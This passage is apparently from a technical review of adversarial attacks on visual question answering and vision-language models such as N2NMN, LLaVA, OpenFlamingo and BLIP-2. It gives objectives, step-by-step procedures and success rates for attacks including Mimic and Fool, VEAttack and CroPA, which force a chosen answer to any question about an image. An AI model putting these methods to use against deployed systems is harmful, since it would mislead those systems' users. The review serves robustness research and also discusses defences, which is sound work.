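Under every attack, accuracy fell most on questions about colour. *Attend and Attack* reduced it from 62.3% to 12.8% on these questions, from 66.8% to 37.0% on yes/no questions, and only from 31.7% to 30.9% on questions with a number as the answer. The yes/no accuracy is below the 50% expected from random guessing. A perturbation that only hid the visual evidence should leave a model guessing, so this result suggests that the noise supplied evidence for the opposite answer.

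These figures by question type need caution because they are inconsistent with the overall ones. The single-step method's falls by type average to its overall fall of 13.2 points only if colour questions make up about two-thirds of the test. With that share, *Attend and Attack* would have lowered the model's overall score by at least 32 points, but Sharma and colleagues report 27.7.

They also noticed that attacks that distorted the attention map usually produced a wrong answer. They illustrated this with one image and the question "what is in the top right corner?" The model kept its correct answer, "tree", under two attacks that left its attention mostly unchanged, but answered "coca-cola", "chips" or "pole" under three that shifted it.

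### Holding attention still

In a follow-up study, *Induced Attention Invariance*, Sharma, Kalra and Morency (2019) quantified this observation and then intervened on the attention itself. They compared attention maps before and after attack in three VQA models. They measured the correlation between the two maps, which falls when the model attends to different regions, and the variance within a map, which falls when attention spreads out. Both fell under attack in all three models.

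They then retrained the models with an additional loss,

$$L_{\text{IAI}}=\mathbb E_I\,\mathbb E_A\left[\left\lVert\frac{\partial A}{\partial I}\right\rVert^2\right],$$

where $I$ is the image and $A$ the attention map, taken before the scores become weights that sum to one. The derivative measures how strongly attention responds to a small change in the pixels. Penalising it teaches a model to keep looking at the same place when the image changes slightly.

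For each model they averaged the relative fall in accuracy over three standard gradient attacks, all untargeted.

| Model | Accuracy without attack: usual training | With the added loss | Relative fall under attack: usual training | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show, Ask, Attend and Answer | 60.1% | 59.3% | 28.0% | 12.1% |
| Attention on Attention | 64.5% | 63.8% | 24.9% | 11.8% |
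| Bilinear Attention Network | 70.1% | 69.5% | 18.2% | 8.4% |

When Sharma and colleagues made attention less sensitive, the damage fell by more than half. This is better evidence than the attention maps alone that moving attention causes some of the wrong answers. The remaining damage may have come from altered features in places the model was still attending to, or from attention that still moved a little.

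However, the retrained models may still have harmful perturbations that the three attacks could no longer find, because gradient attacks follow the derivatives that the added loss makes small. Sharma and colleagues report no attack designed for the retrained models, and Xu and colleagues had already observed that later attacks broke almost all the defences proposed for image classifiers.

*Robustness Analysis of Visual QA Models by Basic Questions* (2017) found that attention-based VQA models were generally more robust. The study added related questions to the main one as noise, so the result does not carry over to altered pixels.

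Evidence from newer systems still consists mostly of pictures. *XSPA* (2026) perturbs only a thin X-shaped set of pixels whose position does not depend on the image. It compares heatmaps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which regions influenced an output. The heatmaps often form compact peaks on the main object in clean images, but in altered images they break up or drift towards the background, both for large objects such as elephants and for small ones such as phones. The heatmaps come from a separate analysis and are not the model's own attention weights.

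### Noise in the background only

Chaturvedi and Garain (2020), in *Attacking vqa systems via adversarial background noise*, used a targeted attack that altered only background pixels. Such noise should do little harm if attention confined the damage to the regions a model attends to. They tested the attack on N2NMN and on the MAC network, which reasons in several steps and attends to the image at each one.

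When the target answer was in the same category as the original, the attack always succeeded against both models on 1,000 image-question pairs from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple solid objects. On SHAPES, a simpler dataset of coloured figures, it succeeded against N2NMN 68.9% of the time. Chaturvedi and Garain also report high success with same-category targets on 500 pairs from VQA v2, which uses ordinary photographs. Chaturvedi's thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems* (2022), describes the noise these attacks needed as minimal.

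An attacker can change a model's answer about an object without altering the object itself. The paper's supplementary material includes a photograph for which N2NMN answered "1" to "How many people are in the photo?" and then "6" after the background changed. If N2NMN used its `count` module for this question, the background noise must have changed the attention map, perhaps by making empty areas resemble people.

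Background noise could change the answers to questions about colour or shape in two ways. The altered background cells may attract attention, or the image encoder may carry the disturbance into the features at the object. The success rates do not distinguish between these explanations. Background cells are also not always unattended, because a model may give weight to the ground around an object even when it answers correctly. A stricter test would restrict the noise to cells that had almost no attention weight before the attack. Background also makes up most of a typical CLEVR scene, so the attacker can alter many pixels.

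Chaturvedi and Garain also tried target answers from another category, much as Xu and colleagues had done. On CLEVR, the attack succeeded in 22.3% of cases against N2NMN and 73.9% against the MAC network. When the question was how many things were metal cylinders or metal blocks, the attack changed the MAC network's answer from "2" to "red". So a question does not always restrict a model to the right type of answer. CLEVR has a short list of possible answers, made up of colours, shapes, materials, sizes, numbers, "yes" and "no", so these results may not be comparable with those for MCB, which chooses from 3,000 answers. But N2NMN and the MAC network were tested on the same dataset, so the difference between them must come from how they process the question and the image.

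Some failed attacks came close. When the question asked for a colour and the target was "cube", N2NMN answered "cylinder", a shape, as the attacker wanted, but the wrong one.

### One altered image, one question

Xu and colleagues tested each altered image only with the question used to compute it, in both the main experiments and the appendices. Their results cannot show whether a model misled into calling the bicycle blue would still find the dog and count three cars. The same is true of *Attend and Attack*, whose perturbations depend on the attention for one question. Later experiments on newer models measured how much such attacks affect answers to other questions.

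Xu and colleagues tested whether a perturbation computed for one model also works on the other with the question unchanged. Of the 100 perturbations they computed against MCB on the hand-picked cases, 79 also worked on N2NMN, and 60 of the 100 computed against N2NMN also worked on MCB. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that targeted perturbations computed for one model almost never worked on another. Xu and colleagues attributed their own high rates to the image encoder. MCB and N2NMN both use features from the same pre-trained network, ResNet-152, and differ only in what they do with those features.

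The two models differ in how they fuse image and question and how they compute attention, yet the same altered features often led both to the same wrong answer. Much of the perturbation's effect must therefore be present in the features that all questions about the picture share.

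## Copying another image's features without knowing the question

If much of a perturbation's effect comes through the features that MCB and N2NMN share, an attacker might target those features alone, without using the question.

### The argument in symbols

Write the model's answer as $g(v(x),q)$. The encoder $v$ turns the image $x$ into features, and $g$ stands for everything after that, including fusion, attention and the choice of an answer. Suppose an attacker changes $x$ into an image $x'$ whose features equal those of some other image $z$. Then, for every question $q$,

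$$v(x')=v(z)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(v(x'),q)=g(v(z),q).$$

The proof substitutes one image's features for another's. Suppose $z$ shows a cat beside a blue bicycle on an empty road, and the model answers questions about it correctly. If the attacker gives the street photograph the features of $z$, the model answers "cat", "blue" and "0" to the three questions, and gives $z$'s answer to any other question too. Attention does not prevent this, because the model computes its attention weights from the features and the question, and both are the same as they would be for $z$. The attacker does not need to know the question or $g$. *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems* (2024) makes the same point about navigation models, which will treat every image that shares a stop sign's representation as a stop sign.

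The argument does not prove that such an $x'$ exists, or that one exists that still looks like the street. N2NMN's encoder maps 602,112 pixel values to 401,408 features, so some different images must have the same features. But those images might look alike to a person, in which case copying features would be harmless.

Work on image classifiers suggests that they need not look alike. Sabour and colleagues, whose attack *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews, altered a photograph until its hidden-layer features resembled those of a target image from another class. When they converted the altered photograph's features back into a picture, the result resembled the target. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the problem they solved:

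$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert \phi_k(x')-\phi_k(z)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty<\delta .$$

Here $\phi_k$ gives the features at layer $k$, and $\delta$ is the most that any pixel value may change. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) found the same weakness in vision transformers, the kind of encoder that most newer VQA models use. It found pictures with very similar features that looked nothing alike, as well as pictures that nobody could tell apart despite their very different features.

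In practice the copy is never exact. Suppose that, for a question $q$, a change of size $\epsilon$ in the features moves the score of each possible answer by at most $L_q\epsilon$. If the model's preferred answer for $z$ leads the runner-up by a margin $m_q$, that answer survives as long as

$$\lVert v(x')-v(z)\rVert<\frac{m_q}{2L_q}.$$

A near copy should therefore fail first on questions where the model was almost undecided about $z$, or where small changes in the features have a large effect. Nobody knows $L_q$ for a real model, and it may be very large, so only an experiment can show how close the copy must be.

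The argument also changes if the encoder takes the question as input. Matching features for a question about colour then doesn't guarantee that they match for a question about the number of cars. Most such models, however, have an earlier stage that doesn't use the question. InstructBLIP's features have the form $h(u(x),q)$, where $u$ is the frozen image encoder and $h$ the Q-Former, so an attacker who copies $u(z)$ still gets $z$'s answers to every question. This is harder because the attacker must match the encoder's full output rather than the Q-Former's much smaller one. Only a model that combined the question with the image from its first layer would leave the attacker nothing to copy except the pixels.

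### A blank image that answers like a photograph

Chaturvedi and Garain tested the argument on N2NMN with an attack they called Mimic and Fool. It searches for an image $I$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert v(\operatorname{trunc}(I))-v(z)\big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $z$ is the photograph to imitate, $d$ is the number of features, and $\operatorname{trunc}$ keeps the pixel values between 0 and 255. The search starts from an all-black image and takes 2,000 steps. No question or answer appears in the loss. N2NMN also leaves the weights of its ResNet-152 as they were after training on photographs, so an attacker needs nothing from the VQA model itself.

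The photograph $z$ is an exact solution to this problem, but the search doesn't find it. A convolutional network discards much of a picture's spatial detail, so many images can match the features of $z$. On a standard index of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the imitations scored about 0.0006 against the photographs they imitated.

Chaturvedi and Garain made one imitation for each of 1,000 photographs, which have 5,208 image-question pairs in VQA v2. An attack succeeded if N2NMN gave the same answer for the imitation as for the original, whether or not that answer was correct. This is the right criterion because an imitation that copies the original's features should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

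They first excluded the pairs for which N2NMN gave the same answer for the black image and the photograph, since a match there would not show whether features had been copied. In 3,049 of the remaining 3,501 pairs (87.1%), the search changed the answer from the one for the black image to the one for the photograph. For one photograph, N2NMN's answers for the black image were "1" hand, "kitchen" and "yes, a recent photo", while its answers for both the imitation and the photograph were "4", "school" and "no".

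This control rules out successes that come from the language prior alone, but not lucky successes on yes/no questions. If the black image gets "yes" and the photograph gets "no", any noise that happens to flip the answer counts as a success. Luck is unlikely to explain the answer "school", though, or a success rate as high as 87%. Comparing each imitation with imitations of other photographs, or reporting yes/no questions separately, would have made the control stricter.

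The imitations look like coloured noise to a person, even when the model detects a school in them, so they are not perturbations in the sense used so far. The experiment supports the encoder argument by showing that very different images can share nearly all the features N2NMN relies on. It does not show that an image with the copied features exists within a few levels per pixel of any given photograph.

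### Starting from a real photograph

In a variant called One Image Many Outputs, Chaturvedi and Garain started from a photograph of a plastic tray of food and added noise until its features matched those of each of the 1,000 photographs in turn. They set no hard limit on the noise, but kept it small by taking only 500 steps and halving the initial learning rate. After they discarded 1,713 pairs in the same way as before, 72.8% of the attacks succeeded. So the image could still look like a tray while N2NMN answered most questions as if it showed another scene. They tested only this one starting photograph, and others may be easier or harder.

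Ignoring the question required some extra noise. The variant changed the tray image by roughly 11 levels out of 255 on average, judging by the signal-to-noise ratios in the paper. Xu and colleagues' question-specific attack needed about 5 levels from the same starting image and always succeeded. Chaturvedi and Garain explain that a task-specific attack can also exploit weaknesses in the later parts of the model, and can stop as soon as the model gives the wanted answer.

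They also claim to save a lot of time, because one image serves for every question. By their timings, the variant took 36.5 seconds per image, against 8.8 seconds per question for Xu and colleagues' attack, so it is faster overall from the fifth question onwards. VQA v2 has about five questions per image. The version that starts from black takes about two and a half minutes, as long as Xu and colleagues' attack takes for about 17 questions. I think the greater advantage is that the attack covers questions the attacker never sees.

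The features an attacker copies are specific to one encoder. Chaturvedi and Garain repeated the experiment with two captioning models, one built on the Inception-v3 network and the other on VGG16. They took 1,000 images of a tray of food, altered to imitate the features of other photographs in the Inception model, and gave them to the VGG model. It produced only 15 different captions, all suitable for a tray of food.

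The attack can still succeed against an encoder that never gives two images the same features. Chaturvedi and Garain tried it on i-RevNet, an image classifier designed so that every image can be recovered from its features, which makes an exact copy of another image's features impossible. This time they set a hard limit on the pixel changes, and they tested whether an image from one class would receive the label of the image it imitated. With changes of at most 2 levels per pixel value, 86 of 100 attempts succeeded, and with at most 10 levels all of them did. Two images can therefore have different features that are still close enough for the classifier to give both the same label. But the test involved only one label per image. To mislead a VQA model whatever the question, the altered image has to produce the other image's answers to many questions, and some of those answers may depend on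 the differences that remain.

### Pushing features away instead of copying them

Most later attacks on features have a simpler aim. They push an image's features away from where they were, without choosing another image to imitate:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;D\big(v(x+\delta),\,v(x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how different two sets of features are. The substitution no longer tells the attacker what answers to expect. The altered features may not correspond to any scene, and an answer can survive if it didn't depend on what changed.

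In *VQAttack*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested three such attacks (DR, FDA and SSP) as baselines for their own method. They computed perturbations on a pre-trained vision-language model and applied them to models that other researchers had tuned for VQA. They used 6,000 questions from VQA v2 and 1,000 from TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture. Every target model had answered all of these questions correctly before the attack. An attack succeeded if the model gave any answer outside the set of correct ones.

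When the target was the tuned version of the same model, SSP succeeded on 42% to 61% of the VQA v2 questions, depending on the model, and on 28% to 50% of the TextVQA questions. DR and FDA succeeded on only 10% to 22% of the VQA v2 questions. Like the altered trays, SSP's feature perturbations were much less effective against a different model, where their average success fell to about 20% on VQA v2 and 13% on TextVQA.

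None of the three baselines includes a question or an answer in its objective. However, the pre-trained models take in text along with the image, and the features in their later layers depend on that text. The perturbations are therefore certain to be independent of the question only if the attack uses features from the image encoder alone. Yin and colleagues' own method uses the question and the correct answers, and also replaces words in the question.

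In one of their comparisons, with TCL as the source model and VLMO-Base as the target, they first disturbed only the image encoder's features, then also disturbed those of the layers that combine image and text. The second attack succeeded markedly more often. Features that already reflect the question may be a better target for an attacker who knows it, but the second attack also disturbed more layers, which could have helped by itself.

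### Disturbing the tokens that a language model receives

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents VT-Attack, which targets models that pass an encoder's output to a large language model. The attack maximises a sum of three losses, with the perturbation limited to 8/255.

- The feature loss moves each image token away from its original value.
- The relation loss groups the clean tokens into clusters, which tend to follow objects and regions, and moves each altered token away from the centre of its old cluster.
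- The semantics loss makes the encoder's summary of the whole image less similar to a caption of it.

The attack never uses a question. It uses a caption only in the semantics loss, and it works as well on questions when the caption is left out. Wang and colleagues tested it on Otter, a model built on CLIP, with short questions such as "Can you see animals in this image?" Human judges marked 71.5% of Otter's answers wrong under the full attack, 72.3% without the caption, and 31.5% with the semantics loss alone. With tiny random noise instead, they marked 11.4% wrong, which is presumably how often Otter is wrong anyway.

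An attack that worked through the model's output text rather than its features misled Otter on 81.2% of caption requests but only 13.7% of short questions. So a perturbation can ruin a description of the image while hardly affecting short answers about it. This makes VT-Attack's success on short questions more informative, since it cannot be a side effect of spoiling captions.

The altered images do not seem to contain a coherent false scene. Wang and colleagues gave the same altered image to several models and got unrelated answers. LLaVA described a dog on the ground as "a person holding a cellphone", and for some images it only repeated fragments such as "the question, the question". It also could no longer sensibly answer "What is artificial intelligence?", which has nothing to do with the picture. Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA's simple linear connection passes on the corruption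 more directly than larger modules do. Some of LLaVA's wrong answers may therefore come from damage to its use of language, which would lower its score even on questions it could have answered without the image.

### What knowing the question adds

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses no text, only the image and the encoder. It minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and altered patch tokens. CLIP also produces a class token that summarises the picture, but in vision-language models the language model usually receives the patch tokens. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with pixel changes limited to 4/255, disturbing the class token lowered the VQA v2 score from 74.5 to 50.0, and disturbing the patch tokens lowered it to 38.4.

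They also proved that a linear connection cannot absorb the change. If the connecting matrix $W$ has smallest singular value $\sigma_{\min}$, then

$$\lVert \Delta v\,W\rVert_F\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}\,\lVert\Delta v\rVert_F .$$

They measured a $\sigma_{\min}$ of about 0.6 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so any change in the tokens keeps at least 60% of its size when it reaches the language model. The bound doesn't cover how the language model uses that change. In one of their examples, the attacked model still correctly answered a question about a monitor's brand.

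Changing the tokens substantially is apparently not hard. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) reports that an image's CLIP features can change substantially while the image looks almost the same to a person.

Mei and colleagues compared their attack with APGD, a white-box form of projected gradient descent that uses the prompt and the correct output. They also tested APGD's perturbations on tasks other than the ones they were computed for. OK-VQA is a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge.

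| Attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, limit 4/255 | Text used to compute it | Score on VQA v2 | Score on OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.5 | 58.9 |
| APGD, computed for the same dataset | Questions and correct answers | 25.3 | 14.6 |
| APGD, computed for captions | Prompt and correct captions | 45.9 | 25.7 |
| APGD, computed for the other question dataset | Other questions and their answers | 53.3 | 41.7 |
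| VEAttack | None | 38.4 | 21.9 |

An attack that used the question and its answer lowered the VQA v2 score by 49 points, while VEAttack, which targets the encoder and uses neither, lowered it by 36. On OK-VQA the drops were 44 and 37 points. VEAttack therefore did about three-quarters or more of the other attack's damage without the question. Perturbations computed for one question dataset lowered scores on the other much less than VEAttack did. Those computed for captions transferred better, perhaps because a caption depends on more of the picture than an answer to one question.

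Even this gap may overstate how much knowing the question helps an attack. In Mei and colleagues' tests, VT-Attack lowered the same model's VQA v2 score to 21.4 without the question, which is below the score under APGD. VT-Attack ran for 1,000 steps, ten times as many as VEAttack, and also used a caption. At a limit of 2/255, VEAttack instead did more damage, lowering the score to 42.9 against 53.6 for VT-Attack. The breakdown in LLaVA's language that Wang and colleagues observed might explain the score of 21.4, because a model that answers in fragments gets no credit even on yes/no questions.

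VEAttack reduced caption scores far more than answer scores. Averaged over three models, the standard caption score fell by 94.5% and the VQA v2 score by 45.2%. Mei and colleagues attribute this to attention. When the models answered questions, they gave the words of the instruction more weight than when they wrote captions (0.47 against 0.35) and the image slightly less (0.08 against 0.10). A language prior would produce the same pattern, because a question narrows down the plausible answers even without usable visual evidence, whereas a request to describe the picture gives the model almost no information about what it shows.

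If the weakness lies in the encoder, a more robust encoder should help every model built on it. Mei and colleagues replaced CLIP with FARE, a version trained on perturbed images, and attacked each at 8/255. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 3.7 with CLIP, but only from 102.4 to 48.6 with FARE. Perturbations computed on CLIP hardly affected the FARE version, which still scored 100.4, but those computed on FARE cut the CLIP version's score to 38.7. The gain for question answering may well be smaller than for captions, since the answer scores had less room to fall. Other attacks target different points in the image-processing path, such as the Q-Former's output and the value vectors inside the encoder's attention layers.

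## Making one image draw the same answer from every prompt

Disturbing an image's features can make a model answer unseen questions wrongly, but the attacker can't control what the wrong answers are. To control them, the attacker chooses one answer and looks for an altered image that makes the model give it to every question. Asked about the dog, the bicycle or the cars in the street photograph, the model would then always answer "unknown". The owner of a private photograph might also want this, to stop a model from telling strangers what the picture shows.

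To control the answer, the attacker has to compute the loss from the model's output, which depends on the prompt (the text a user supplies with the image). So a perturbation computed with one prompt may work only for that prompt.

### How much can depend on the wording

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, tested the effect of changing only a question's wording. They computed untargeted perturbations for 1,000 examples from VQA v2 against the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, with a limit of 8/255. Another language model, instructed to keep each question's meaning and correct answer, then rephrased the questions. LLaVA answered the rephrased questions about the same perturbed images.

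| Attack on LLaVA-7B | VQA accuracy, original wording | VQA accuracy, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 68.3 |
| Projected gradient descent | 27.1 | 58.0 |
| APGD, a stronger variant | 26.7 | 48.8 |

Rewording recovered about half of the accuracy lost to APGD and almost three-quarters of that lost to the simpler attack. LLaVA's encoder produces the same output for an altered image under either wording, so that output must still have contained much of the evidence for the right answers.

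Language priors could explain part of the recovery, but they hardly explain a similar result with captions. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a random string of letters and digits before the request for a caption, LLaVA's score on images altered with APGD rose from 12.5 to 94.6, against 119.0 for clean images. The details in those captions could not have come from the prompt, so they must have come from the altered image. The perturbations exploited the way LLaVA combined its image tokens with one particular text, and left much of the visual information intact.

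### From one prompt to prompts that resist

*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether one altered image can mislead a model across a thousand prompts. It compares three ways of computing the image, all based on projected gradient descent.

Single-P uses one prompt and lowers the loss for the target answer $y^t$. Multi-P does the same for a set of $k$ prompts at once:

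$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(\theta,x+\delta,q_i,y^t).$$

Their own method, the Cross-Prompt Attack or CroPA, also changes the prompts while it computes the image. A language model turns each word or part of a word into a vector, called its embedding, before it does anything else. CroPA adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the embeddings $e(q)$ of a prompt and chooses it to make the target answer less likely:

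$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\eta}\;L\big(\theta,x+\delta,e(q)+\eta,y^t\big).$$

Suppose the target is "unknown" and the prompt is "How many cars are there?" The altered pixels raise the probability of "unknown", while the altered embeddings lower it. The image then has to change further until the model answers "unknown" despite the altered embeddings.

1. Pick one of the prompts at random and add its current perturbation to its embeddings.
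2. Run the model on the altered image and the altered prompt, and compute the loss for the target answer.
3. Move every pixel value one small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip the image to the size limit.
4. After every $N$ image steps, move the prompt's embeddings one step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. At the end, keep the image and throw the prompt perturbations away.

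When the attack is tested, users type ordinary text and the attacker controls only the image, so the results measure the effect of the image alone.

The paper's pseudo-code does not match the formula, probably by mistake. It computes both gradients at the original prompt, so the loop updates the altered prompts without using them. Followed literally, it would be equivalent to Multi-P. The paper's text, however, describes adding both perturbations before running the model. *Revisiting CroPA* (Mittal, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments with Luo and colleagues' released code and again found a clear advantage over Multi-P. It reprints the same pseudo-code, but its own extension of the method takes the image's gradient at the altered prompt.

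### How often the model gave the chosen answer

The main experiments used OpenFlamingo-9B, an open-source version of Flamingo. Its language model draws on image features through added attention layers. Luo and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, twice the limit in many other attacks on recent models. They chose "unknown" as the target because models rarely give that answer without an attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if the output was exactly that word. Multi-P and CroPA each used ten prompts.

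| Prompts put to OpenFlamingo | Single-P | Multi-P | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the particular image, from VQA v2 | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| General questions that could go with any image | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Requests to classify the image | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Requests for a caption | 5% | 31% | 34% |

Success in every row more than doubled with ten prompts instead of one. Perturbing the prompts then removed most of the remaining failures on questions but added little for captions. The weak result for captions seems to come from OpenFlamingo, since CroPA succeeded on 84% of caption requests to BLIP-2, close to its 86% on general questions.

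CroPA made OpenFlamingo answer "metaphor" to 99% of the image-specific questions, and "very good" to 97%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the results for MCB and N2NMN, where Xu and colleagues forced answers of the wrong type less than 8% of the time. A larger perturbation probably doesn't explain the difference, because CroPA's limit of 16/255 allows less overall change than Xu and colleagues did.

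Xu and colleagues' attack seemed limited to answers that some photograph would produce, and no photograph makes "metaphor" a sensible answer to "How many cars are there?" But a newer model can write any text, so an altered image may work more like an instruction about what to write than like false evidence about the street. Luo and colleagues did not test this idea, but it would explain why changing the question does so little to stop the attack.

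The choice of target text affected success. Luo and colleagues noted that "not sure", a natural answer for a model, was harder to force than "metaphor", and concluded that neither meaning, length nor frequency determines how hard a text is to force. They tried only about a dozen texts, so they could have missed a pattern. CroPA's advantage over Multi-P also shrank for some longer texts. On image-specific questions, CroPA forced "I cannot answer" 67% of the time, against 66% for Multi-P, and "I need a new phone" 85% of the time, against 86%.

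Lowering the limit on pixel changes from 16/255 to 8/255 reduced CroPA's success rate to 75% on image-specific questions, 53% on general ones and 3% on captions. Raising the limit to 32/255 increased success on both kinds of question to at least 98%, but the average over all four kinds of prompt rose only from 74% to 75%.

### Adding prompts

If Multi-P fails because ten prompts are too few, an attacker could use more. Luo and colleagues tried up to 100 prompts. The table gives the average success over the four kinds of prompt. With a single prompt, Multi-P is the same as Single-P.

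| Prompts used to compute the image | OpenFlamingo: Multi-P | OpenFlamingo: CroPA | BLIP-2: Multi-P | BLIP-2: CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44% | 34% | 60% |
| 5 | 56% | 70% | 58% | 82% |
| 10 | 62% | 74% | 71% | 86% |
| 50 | 57% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| 100 | 60% | 77% | 69% | 92% |

Multi-P gained nothing beyond ten prompts on either model. CroPA kept improving with more prompts, slowly on OpenFlamingo and a little faster on BLIP-2. It already did better with five prompts than Multi-P did with 100. More computation doesn't explain the difference either, since CroPA passed an average of 60% within 500 steps, while Multi-P needed more than 1,000.

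In an untargeted version of the attack, the attacker raises the loss for the model's original answer, and any different output counts as a success. With ten prompts, CroPA changed the output for 77% of image-specific questions and 62% of general ones. The paper does not name the model used in this test, but the targeted attack had higher success rates on both OpenFlamingo (98% and 92%) and BLIP-2 (90% and 86%). Since forcing the answer "unknown" nearly always changes the original answer, the targeted attack was, surprisingly, also better at changing answers.

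This makes sense if different prompts can require different changes to the image. With one target, the attack optimizes the image toward the same output for every prompt in the sample. Without one, it has to steer the model away from "dog", "red" and "3" separately, and a change that displaces one answer may not affect the others. An attacker who only wants wrong answers may do better with a different objective, such as the one in *QAVA*, which disturbs the Q-Former's output.

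### Where the control ends

OpenFlamingo can take a few example images before the one it is asked about. Luo and colleagues computed their perturbations without such examples, then tested them with two. CroPA's success rate fell only from 98% to 96% on image-specific questions and from 92% to 84% on general ones. On captioning, it fell from 34% to 26%. Randomly rotating the image, a simple defence, lowered the success rate by about three points on both kinds of question.

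When Luo and colleagues tested their perturbations on other images as well as other prompts, all three methods had success rates near zero. CroPA's perturbations are therefore question-agnostic but not universal. The pattern that makes a model answer "unknown" about the street seems to work only when combined with the pixels of that photograph.

Targeted perturbations also rarely worked on a different model. Those computed on BLIP-2 made InstructBLIP give the target answer on 4% of image-specific questions and almost never on general ones, and success in the reverse direction was at most 5%. Most of Xu and colleagues' targeted perturbations had transferred between MCB and N2NMN, which share an image encoder. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP also have similar encoders, according to Mittal and colleagues, but this was evidently not enough for transfer. InstructBLIP's Q-Former takes the question as input,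 and the versions tested here use different language models. The poor transfer would fit the idea of a hidden instruction, because vectors that lead one language model to output "unknown" need not have that effect on another.

### Does wider coverage explain it?

Luo and colleagues argue that CroPA does better because its altered prompts cover more of the embedding space than ordinary prompts can. An image that works for the altered prompts will then also work for prompts that weren't used to make it. Their main evidence is a plot of the prompts, made by averaging each prompt's embeddings into a single vector and applying t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page. The altered prompts hardly overlapped with the originals. An ellipse drawn around the original and altered prompts was larger than one drawn around the originals plus a second set of real prompts.

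This is weak support. t-SNE is designed to keep near neighbours together, but the distances between groups and the areas they occupy have no fixed meaning. A larger ellipse therefore doesn't show that the altered prompts cover more of the original space. Averaging also discards word order and most of the differences between words.

Luo and colleagues also converted the altered embeddings back into text by finding the word nearest to each one, which was always the original word. They take this as further support, since it means that CroPA uses points that no readable text can represent and no number of real prompts would have covered. But it also shows that the altered prompts stayed close to the originals. And users can only type real text, so it isn't clear why covering the points between words should help.

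The paper's appendix contains a more convincing explanation. Luo and colleagues tested different prompt step sizes in a variant that updates the image and the prompts equally often. With steps of 0.01, the attack failed to converge. The largest step size that worked, 0.001, gave the highest success rate on new prompts, although its final loss was not the lowest. They suggest that larger steps make the prompts harder to attack, and that optimizing the image against these harder prompts makes it more effective.

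A little calculus shows why a stronger adversary could help. If each number in the embeddings may change by at most a small amount $\rho$, the worst change raises the loss to approximately

$$\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty\le\rho}L(x+\delta,e+\eta)\;\approx\;L(x+\delta,e)+\rho\,\big\lVert\nabla_{e}L(x+\delta,e)\big\rVert_1 .$$

The added term measures how strongly the loss responds to the prompt. By minimising the sum, CroPA looks for an image that produces the target answer and makes the model less sensitive to the wording. Sharma and colleagues used a similar penalty as a defence, but theirs reduced how strongly attention responds to the pixels, while the attacker here reduces the response to the text. The approximation holds only for small changes, and CroPA's may not always be small. Mittal and colleagues let each number in the embeddings move by up to 0.27.

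On this account, the altered prompts need not cover much space, as long as they move in the directions that weaken the attack most. Replacing CroPA's prompt perturbations with random ones of the same size could separate the two explanations, because random changes would widen the coverage without being chosen to counteract the image. If the random changes helped as much, coverage would be the better explanation, but Luo and colleagues report no such test.

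### Repeating the experiments

Mittal and colleagues tested four claims about CroPA: it works for various target texts, it outperforms the other methods regardless of the number of prompts, its success grows with more steps, and it still outperforms them when the model receives example images. They consider all four confirmed. With "unknown" as the target on OpenFlamingo, they measured success rates of 98.8% on image-specific questions, 96.8% on general ones and 42.0% on captions, all slightly higher than the original figures.

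Some details were reproduced less closely. Average success grew with the number of steps, but the curves for individual kinds of prompt were unstable. For the target "not sure", CroPA succeeded on 0.1% of caption requests, compared with 17% in the original paper. With two example images, success on captions fell from 42% to 3%, a much larger drop than in the original paper, while success on image-specific questions stayed at 99%. The results for questions therefore look more reliable than those for captions.

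Mittal and colleagues used the original code and the same random seeds, so their study shows that the results can be repeated but gives less evidence about whether an independent implementation would produce them. They had to fix errors that crashed the code for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and they could not reach the original researchers.

They also report that altering 50 images took more than six hours, or over seven minutes per image, and used 95% of the memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor. The whole study needed about 140 hours of processor time. An attacker has to repeat the process for every new image, but not for every new question about it. The amount of computation was one reason they went on to look for perturbations that work across images, and to steer the value vectors inside the image encoder.

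### A better place to start

CroPA begins from random noise. Mittal and colleagues thought a starting point related to the target answer would work better, since searches that minimise and maximise at the same time are known to be sensitive to where they begin. They gave the target text to Stable Diffusion XL, which generates pictures from descriptions, and then searched for a perturbation within the size limit that brings the photograph's features close to those of the generated picture. Mimic and Fool similarly matches the features of a real photograph, but here the resulting perturbation is only CroPA's starting point. The extra step takes 20 to 25 seconds per image.

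Mittal and colleagues report that the new starting point raised average success on BLIP-2 by 6 to 15 points. Part of that gain comes from a faulty comparison. For the targets "unknown" and "I am sorry", their figures for ordinary CroPA on BLIP-2 match their figures for OpenFlamingo to four decimal places. A fairer baseline for "unknown" is the original paper's BLIP-2 average of 86%. The new starting point's average is 89.8%, about four points higher, with no gain on image-specific questions (89.2% against the original 90%).

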